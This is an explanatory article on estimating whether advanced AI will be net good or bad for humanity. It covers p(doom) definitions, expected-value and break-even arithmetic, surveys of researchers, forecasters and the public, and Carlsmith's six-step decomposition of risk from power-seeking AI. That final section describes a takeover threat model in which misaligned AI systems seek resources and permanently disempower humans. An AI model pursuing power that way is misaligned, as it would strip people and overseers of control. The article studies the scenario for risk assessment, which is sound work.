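# Estimating whether advanced AI will be good or bad for humanity, and why a confident 50/50 is hard to defend

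## What does it mean to say that advanced AI will be net good or bad?

Advanced artificial intelligence could speed up medicine and science and make most people much richer. It could also put many people out of work, give a small group permanent power over everyone else, or kill everyone. Judging whether it will be net good or bad for humanity means estimating how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then weighing the outcomes against each other.

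AI researchers and some philosophers have argued for years about whether advanced AI will be good or bad for humanity. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Percentages now circulate widely, but they refer to different events, so comparing them requires checking how each event is defined.

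### The basic terms

"Advanced AI" is a loose name for what specialists call transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. One of its examples is a system that could do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. The definition depends on a system's effects rather than its inner workings, so a program with no consciousness and few human abilities would qualify if it sped up one important science enough. The category is therefore wider than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform any intellectual task a human can, and wider than superintelligence, which would far exceed humans in virtually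 every domain.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complains that most people take the term to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business conferences, which is usually a much smaller change than he intends. His chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history shows a far larger shift after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. The boundary is still vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would make a set of AI advances "comparable" to such a revolution. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI will be good for humanity simply because one is picturing better office software and the other automated science.

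An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if its founders killed no one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four kinds:

- humanity dies out early
- it survives but stagnates for good
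- it reaches a high level of technology in a form that is dismal and beyond repair
- it reaches that level with good prospects and later ruins them

He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, whether or not it is bad, and allows that some theories of value would rate some extinctions as fairly benign.

A net judgement needs a probability for very good outcomes as well as for very bad ones. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Hilary Greaves, 2023) takes up a term suggested by Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, "existential eucatastrophe", for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad, though the term has not caught on.

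"p(doom)" is the popular name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people use it to mean different things. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several readings: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives, or that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. The estimates Axios collected also refer to different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20% for AI causing extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's number is the highest, but he may be the least pessimistic of the three, because the future can go very badly without humans going extinct.

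A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* uses two invented people to show how much an estimate can depend on the definition of doom. Alice puts doom at 90%, meaning that humanity will lose control of its future. Bob says 5% because he counts only AI killing everyone. He thinks loss of control is 95% likely but considers it an acceptable tradeoff. Alice and Bob nearly agree on the facts and disagree about values, but a reader who saw only their two estimates would not know that.

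A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who would accept either side of an even-money bet on rain tomorrow has a credence of 50% in rain. A p(doom) is normally just the speaker's own credence. When Bostrom writes about risk, he uses a stricter notion, the credence an ideally reasonable observer should hold given the evidence available now. He gives the example of a cave that is unsafe for a person who cannot tell whether it holds a hungry lion, even if it is empty. Greaves separates both of these from objective chance, which a good theory of politics might assign to an event regardless of what anyone believed. She suggests that John F. Kennedy's estimate of the danger of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, "somewhere between one out of three and even", makes sense as an objective chance of this kind.

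Credences should move when evidence comes in. The prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account: a doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred has a certain disease starts from 1% before seeing any test. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and its simplest form uses odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets it out, is

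posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior odds are the odds after the evidence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. (The word "likelihood" here refers to the probability of the evidence given the claim, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls unfortunate but unavoidable.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives odds of 1 to 9 that a certain kind of AI system will deceive its developers. A test then produces a result that is three times as probable if the claim is true. Her odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. A colleague who started at even odds moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and in percentage points they are further apart than before.

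Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Nobody can measure calibration from a single event, so one p(doom) estimate cannot be called well or badly calibrated by itself. People can only check the forecaster's record on other questions.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $4 on tails has an expected value of $5 minus $2, or $3.

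### Three questions that people run together

"Will AI be net good?" can mean any of these:

1. How probable is it that the outcome will be good on balance?
2. Is the expected value positive?
3. Would building the AI be better than the alternative?

The answers can differ. Suppose an operation cures a sore knee nine times in ten and kills the patient the tenth time. It will probably turn out well, but its expected value is terrible. Another operation cures a fatal illness four times in ten and otherwise leaves a scar. It will probably leave the patient with a scar and no cure, but it is well worth having. Even so, the patient should refuse it if a pill works just as well.

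Whether advanced AI is net good can depend on the alternative, which might be never building it, building it twenty years later or building it under tighter rules. The expected value also depends on which outcome is assigned a value of zero. If zero is the world without advanced AI, a positive expected value means that building it is better than not building it. If zero is the world as it is today, a positive expected value doesn't show this, because the world would also change without advanced AI. It might grow richer by other means or suffer a nuclear war.

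The answer to each of these questions depends on the time span. Advanced AI could bring a decade of lost jobs and then a century of plenty, or a decade of plenty and then one of Bostrom's later ruinations. Leaving the end date open does not help. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe worth worrying about is premature extinction.

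The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes a future in which AI takes power from humans while human welfare rises rapidly. People alive at the time might call that a triumph, but many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, would call it an existential catastrophe because it would permanently curtail what humanity could have become. Greaves describes a contrasting case in which some other kind of being replaces humans. From an impartial point of view, this need not be a catastrophe, provided the newcomers were intelligent and could live good lives, but someone who cares specifically about human beings would see it very differently.

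A forecast also depends on what it assumes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that somebody builds transformative AI this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her overall risk is 12%, but her risk given that the AI exists is 20%, and a listener could easily take the two figures for the views of different people. Much of the serious work fixes this condition in advance. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes how contributors to a 2025 conference were told to assume that the technology exists and work out the consequences. Fewer people say what they assume about the human response. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* observes that the risk might be a lot lower under effective worldwide regulation than if nobody acts, and that a number given without such conditions makes the risk look fixed.

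Learning that something has happened can change our expectations for the future by more or less than the event itself changes the future, so a decision about whether to build advanced AI has to rest on what building it would cause. Greaves illustrates the difference with a dictatorship that has taken over the world. People hope to overthrow it, unaware that advanced AI has made it permanent. If they found out, their expectations for the future would collapse, but the discovery itself would do no damage. Similarly, news that a cautious company has released a very capable system might reasonably raise an observer's hopes, since it suggests that the company's tests went well, but it doesn't show that releasing such systems makes the world safer.

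### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. The five outcomes follow a question that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Zero means a neutral outcome.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value | The same, with the worst outcome at −300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 25% | +100 | +25 | +25 |
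| Good | 30% | +20 | +6 | +6 |
| Neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 15% | −20 | −3 | −3 |
| Extremely bad | 10% | −100 | −10 | −30 |
| Expected value | | | **+18** | **−2** |

On these figures a good outcome is more than twice as probable as a bad one, 55% against 25%, and the expected value is +18. If someone accepts every probability in the table but thinks the worst outcome is three times as bad, perhaps because she counts the people who would otherwise have lived later, her expected value is −2. The expected value turns negative once the worst outcome is rated below −280, even with no new evidence about how AI systems behave. Two people could therefore argue about whether the worst outcome has a 10% probability when they actually disagree about whether its value is −100.

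Whether to build advanced AI also depends on the best alternative. If that alternative is worth +25 on the same scale, building is the worse choice despite its +18. If it is worth −10, because the world faces other dangers that AI would help with, then even the person who arrived at −2 should prefer to build.

### The break-even risk

With only two outcomes the arithmetic reduces to a formula. Let G be the size of the gain if things go well, L the size of the loss if they go badly, and p the probability of the loss, with both sizes measured from the alternative to building. The expected value is

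(1 − p) × G − p × L

which equals G − p × (G + L). This is above zero exactly when

p < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of the bad outcome at which expected gains and losses are equal. The gamble is favourable only if the actual probability is lower than this. The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the two are the same size, it is 50%. If the loss is three times the gain, it falls to 25%, at nine times to 10%, and at ninety-nine times to 1%. If the loss is one third the size of the gain, it rises to 75%.

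The same formula explains the flip in the table if the extremely bad outcome is treated as the loss and the other four together as the gain. Those four contribute +28 and have a combined probability of 90%, so their average value is about 31. With a loss of 100, the break-even risk is about 24%, well above the assumed 10%. With a loss of 300, it falls to about 9.4%, so a 10% risk is slightly too high.

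The formula assumes that a person can measure the gain and the loss on one scale, and that she cares only about the average outcome. Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding disaster would require a risk lower than G / (G + L). Finding realistic values for G and L is also much harder than applying the formula.

At p = 50% the expected value becomes (G − L) / 2. With a gain of 100, that is +25 if the loss is 50, zero if the loss is 100, and −100 if the loss is 300. So a person who puts the odds at 50/50 has not yet said whether advanced AI is a good bet, a bad one or a toss-up. It is a toss-up only if she also believes that the gain and the loss are equally large.

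## What estimates have researchers, forecasters and the public given?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Medians from other groups range from below 1% to 25%, but these groups answered different questions.

### The survey of 1,580 researchers

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the newest results, from answers collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

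The researchers estimated the probability of progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The general version sets no deadline and covers more than extinction, since humans could survive but permanently lose control of their future. It is narrower than existential catastrophe because it arguably excludes a human dictator using AI to rule the world forever, which would take power from nearly everyone but not from the human species. A respondent who mainly fears that outcome could honestly give a low probability.

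In October 2023, Grace and colleagues had put the same question to 1,321 researchers. The median then was 5%, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the mean as 16.2%. The median doubled in fourteen months, but this overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more of them choose 10%. The share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, and the mean rose by about two percentage points.

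The researchers also came to expect powerful AI sooner. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the researchers gave this a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, and in 2024 they gave it the same chance by 2042.

Even the newest answers predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. They probably also under-represent people at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result, because people at these companies know the newest systems best but also chose to build them.

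### Good and bad outcomes together

AI Impacts also asks more broadly whether AI will be good or bad for humanity. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good (e.g. "rapid growth in human flourishing") to extremely bad (e.g. human extinction).

In 2023 the median probability was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. The table gives several groups' medians for all five outcomes. The 2016 row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the others come from Grace and colleagues, who also summarise a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers.

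| Respondents | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, all | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2019, separate survey | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| 2023, academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 2023, industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 2023, first degree in Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2023, first degree in North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

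The rows don't add up to 100% because each figure is the middle answer in its column, and the middle answers may come from different people.

Every group gave more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones. Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers' median probability for extremely good outcomes halved, while their median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%.

The medians for academics can replace the invented probabilities in the earlier worked example, where the five outcomes had values of +100, +20, 0, −20 and −100. The expected value is then +7, or −3 if the worst outcome is worth −300 instead. (Scaling the medians up to total 100% would move both results further from zero but would not change their signs.) Even with survey data on all five outcomes, whether the expected value is positive still depends on how bad the worst one would be.

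Few respondents were confident optimists or confident pessimists, and AI Impacts concludes that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. So about a third of all respondents held both views. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

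Someone quoting the 2023 survey could truthfully say that most AI researchers expect good outcomes (68%) or that most see at least a 5% risk of an extremely bad outcome (58%). The 32% who did not lean towards good outcomes include people who thought good and bad equally likely, so it would be wrong to call all of them pessimists.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

A few very high answers raise the mean a lot and barely affect the median. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16%, close to the median and mean of the researchers' answers in 2023. If the last person answered 12% instead, the mean would fall to 6% and the median would stay at 5%. The real answers were at least as spread out. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of the 2023 researchers gave answers from 0% to 70%.

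The median describes a typical respondent. The mean is the estimate of someone who trusts every respondent equally and has no opinion of her own. Which one to use depends on the purpose, and the choice can reverse a decision. For example, if a catastrophe would be six times as bad as success would be good, the break-even risk is one in seven, or about 14%, which is above the 2024 median but below the 2024 mean.

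### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, which makes it possible to measure the effect of the wording. In 2023, some researchers got the general question about extinction or disempowerment, and others got the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. A separate group estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome.

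| Version of the question | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|
| General | 47% |
| Within the next 100 years | 41% |
| Through inability to control AI | 51% |

Adding a deadline lowered the answers, as it should. Naming loss of control as the cause should have lowered them too, because it is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, but the median was 10% rather than 5%. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group rated one way of destroying humanity as more probable than all the ways combined. This is probably because a specific cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

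The gap is larger between the extinction question and the question with five outcomes. In 2023 the mean probability was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment and 9% for an extremely bad outcome. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may remind respondents of the other four, whereas the extinction question mentions only the catastrophe. Some respondents may also not consider disempowerment extremely bad if people go on living well.

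The same problem affects the dates. In 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about every occupation, the year was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

An experiment by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues shows how much wording can change the estimates of people who know little about a subject. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI, and those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave numbers lower by a factor of almost a million. Grace and colleagues, who cite the experiment, suggest that AI researchers may be harder to sway because they work with numbers and know the subject. They still treat the framing effects in their own data as evidence against relying on the exact figures.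 A change of wording can easily produce a difference as large as that between 5% and 10%.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

In 2023, only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, which leaves a lot of room for error. If all the others would have given less than 10% on the general question, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 47% to about 7%. If they would all have given at least 10%, it would rise to about 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey's reliability depends on whether the people who answered differ from those who did not.

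One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's (2024) summary of the survey's results, thought that researchers who didn't respond probably differ from those who did. The reader replied that many AI researchers aren't very worried about the risks. These researchers may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered it differently.

The paper by Grace and colleagues has several answers to this:

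- The invitation described the survey vaguely, so an unconcerned researcher had little reason to think that it was about catastrophe.
- AI Impacts offered respondents $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, which attracted people with no interest in the subject.
- Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, so few people left when they reached the questions about extinction.
- Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

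These make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list, although seniority made little difference to the answers. Low response rates are also normal for surveys of this size. Based on an earlier analysis, Grace and colleagues expected a response rate of about 10% for surveys with over 20,000 invitations.

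Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey after a wave of headlines in January 2024 claiming that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines did exaggerate, because the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The 5% was also the median of answers that ranged from 0% to 100%, not a figure researchers agreed on. These are faults in the reporting, so a reader can acknowledge them and still take the survey seriously.

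In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that people underrate the survey because of misunderstandings, and she accepts that her terse account of the 2022 round may be partly responsible. One easily missed strength is that the survey asked about extinction-level outcomes in four different ways, with each respondent considering two. On each version, a majority of those asked gave at least 5%. This is good evidence that the concern does not come from one oddly worded question, but it does not show what the researchers who never replied think.

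Respondents who had thought more about the subject also gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 9% against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about AI risk may lead people to take it more seriously, or people who already take it seriously may spend more time thinking about it. The paper's appendix is an unreliable guide to the size of this effect because two of its tables appear to conflict. In one, 71% of the group that had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. In the next, that group's median is 5%, which is impossible unless the two tables define the group differently.

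Besides low response rates, surveys can also mislead when readers take researchers' main concerns as a measure of how likely they think extinction is. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more from day to day about disinformation. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% for an AI system causing a catastrophe.

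### Forecasters and safety specialists

Forecasters with strong track records have given much lower numbers than AI researchers. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants included 88 superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general.

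People who work on AI safety are at the other end of the range. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a meeting on the subject. On average, they put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 34%.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
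| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
| AI safety and existential risk leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

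The highest median is about 66 times the lowest, but the two groups estimated different outcomes. The safety leaders' figure includes futures in which humans survive without power, all of which the superforecasters' figure leaves out. It may also include nuclear war and pandemics, since the outcome's definition doesn't specify a cause. The two surveys are also more than three years apart.

Self-selection is strongest among the safety leaders. Hardly anyone makes a career of preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely, and the 59 are only those who agreed to share their answers publicly. The superforecasters have no such stake in the subject, but they know less about it. People disagree about whether their success on short-range questions carries over to an unprecedented event.

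The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* looks at damage short of extinction, which most estimates of extinction risk would leave out. In it, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster expect the number of authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies to stay at about two.

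*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a far lower threshold for catastrophe, giving as examples more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts from around the world rated 24 risks from AI. They judged that, if business continues as usual, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe between 2025 and 2030.

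These figures look much more alarming than those of AI Impacts, but a cyberattack or a market crash could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. The risks overlap, so this overstates what the experts believe. Even so, a person could consider a catastrophe of this kind likely and still give a p(doom) of 1%.

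In the newest poll of researchers, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers. The poll ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the poll can't show whether the events of 2026 have changed researchers' minds.

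### The public

The public is less hopeful than experts. Portfolio cites a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Some of the other 83% of adults may have been unsure or expected a mixture of good and bad effects, rather than harm.

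This question covers one country over twenty years, and respondents weren't asked for probabilities. An expert who expects two decades of growth followed by a serious risk of extinction could truthfully answer "positive". The 56% is therefore consistent with a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment.

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In the poll, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

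The first figure is a share of people, not a 53% chance of extinction, and nobody knows what probability each person had in mind. One person might call a 20% risk "somewhat likely" because the stakes are so high, while another might use the phrase only for risks above 50%. The poll shows that the fear is widespread, but its results can't be compared directly with the researchers' estimates.

### The statements of September 2026

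Individuals gave the percentages that reached the largest audience. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning with his estimate of over 10% within a decade, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

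Other well-known researchers were less specific or less pessimistic. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is close to the average in the AI Impacts survey. Paul Christiano, who works on keeping AI systems under human control, gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

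These are personal opinions from people who chose to speak in a week when a colleague's warning was in the news. Researchers who think the risk is negligible had much less reason to post a percentage, so counting these statements can't show what most researchers believe. The speakers do know the technology well, so their reasons deserve attention.

The conditions attached to these estimates are also easily lost in reporting. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly says in its text that Hubinger was talking about the next decade. Its summary says "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to a little over three. Its headline omits the time limit and changes "greater than 10%" to 10%.

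### What language models answer

AI systems have also been asked for estimates, and their answers vary much less than the researchers'. In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each model five times at every setting for how long it reasons before replying. The median was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe in 88% of the answers.

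Although the 241 models agree, their answers aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, which developers then shaped further in training. The prompt may also have influenced the models, because it described four possible causes of catastrophe, with examples such as bioterrorism and power-seeking AI. AI Impacts' question has no such list.

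Two results are harder to explain as simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best estimate but raised the upper end of its plausible range. Kauk does not claim that the better models' estimates are more accurate, since price is only a rough guide to ability.

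Someone who asks several chatbots this question will probably get a figure near 10% from each and could easily conclude that the experts agree.

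## How are estimates built up from smaller questions?

Many people who estimate the risk from AI split the question into smaller ones, answer each, and combine the answers. Forecasters call this decomposition. It helps critics see which step they disagree with, but the way the question is split can change the final estimate a great deal, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same.

### Carlsmith's six steps

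The best-known decomposition is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. It covers one danger, that humans permanently lose power to AI systems they can't control. Carlsmith argues that a system that plans well will tend to seek money, computing power and influence, even if it has no hostility to humans, because these help with almost any goal. This is dangerous if the system is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.

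The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave these probabilities for events up to 2070, with each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
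| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
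| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave step 3 only 40% partly because ordinary testing might expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them, and companies would risk lawsuits and public anger by releasing one. He was also unsure about step 5, because AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and still be a long way from taking all power from humans.

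Carlsmith meant the total of about 5% as a rough estimate. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The total can vary this much without extreme probabilities for any step. If all six steps had the same probability, 46% would give a total of about 1%, and 86% would give about 40%.

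In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. His note about the change gives no new figures for the steps, but modest increases would be enough to pass 10%. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because Carlsmith chose them before ChatGPT existed, and step 1 in particular looks too low. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042. That milestone is more demanding than his, and the date is 28 years before his deadline. Setting step 1 to 100% and keeping his other figures gives about 8%.

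The remaining 95% includes futures in which nobody builds such systems before 2070, a dictator uses obedient AI to take over, or the catastrophe comes after 2070, so it is not the probability of a good outcome.

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, which varied widely. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave the six steps probabilities of 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to about 3.5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about AI for many years, reached a figure of over 77%.

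### Why each step must assume the earlier ones

For three steps A, B and C, the rule for combining probabilities is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This method works even when the steps depend on each other. It goes wrong only when a person uses the probability of B by itself instead of the probability of B given A.

Suppose a building has two fire doors and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both doors fail together 1% of the time. But if doors usually fail because the owner has stopped paying for maintenance, the second is much more likely to fail when the first does. If it fails in 80% of those cases, both fail 8% of the time, and multiplying 10% by 10% underestimates the risk that both fail by a factor of eight.

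The steps towards an AI catastrophe are also related to each other. If safe systems turn out to be very hard to build (step 3), accidents become more likely (step 4). Carlsmith says the probability of step 4 rises a lot once one assumes steps 2 and 3. In a shorter version of the argument that leaves out step 2, he lowers the probability of step 3 from 40% to 35%. He thinks that without strong incentives to build these systems, fewer unsafe ones would look attractive enough to use.

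### How the structure changes the total

An argument is conjunctive if all of its steps must happen for the conclusion to be true. It is disjunctive if there are several routes to the conclusion and any one of them is enough. The totals can differ sharply:

| Structure | Probability of each | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps, all required for disaster | 80% | 26% |
| Six steps, all required for disaster | 90% | 53% |
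| Six independent routes, any one enough for disaster | 10% | 47% |

The first two results are 0.8⁶ and 0.9⁶. The third is 1 − 0.9⁶, because humanity has to avoid all six routes and has a 90% chance of avoiding each.

Most people have poor intuitions about multiplying several probabilities, which is a good reason to do it explicitly. Someone who thinks that each of six steps towards disaster is 80% likely may be surprised that the total is only 26%. Someone who thinks that humanity has a 90% chance of handling each of six dangers may be just as surprised that this implies a 47% chance of disaster.

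By the same arithmetic, an estimate of 50% requires a probability of about 89% for each of six necessary steps, or about 11% for each of six independent routes. Two people can therefore both say "50/50" even though one thinks every step in a single story is very likely and the other thinks each of several stories is unlikely.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, argues that long chains of steps make almost anything look improbable, which he calls the multiple stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each one. That comes to about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. One surprising result can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate popular enough to survive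 the first few stages was much more likely to survive the rest.

Carlsmith's report lists three ways in which a chain like his can mislead:

- People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they give the later ones probabilities that are too low.
- They are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 80% would give a certain event a probability of 26% if she split it into six steps, and 11% if she split it into ten.
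- The conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives of step 2.

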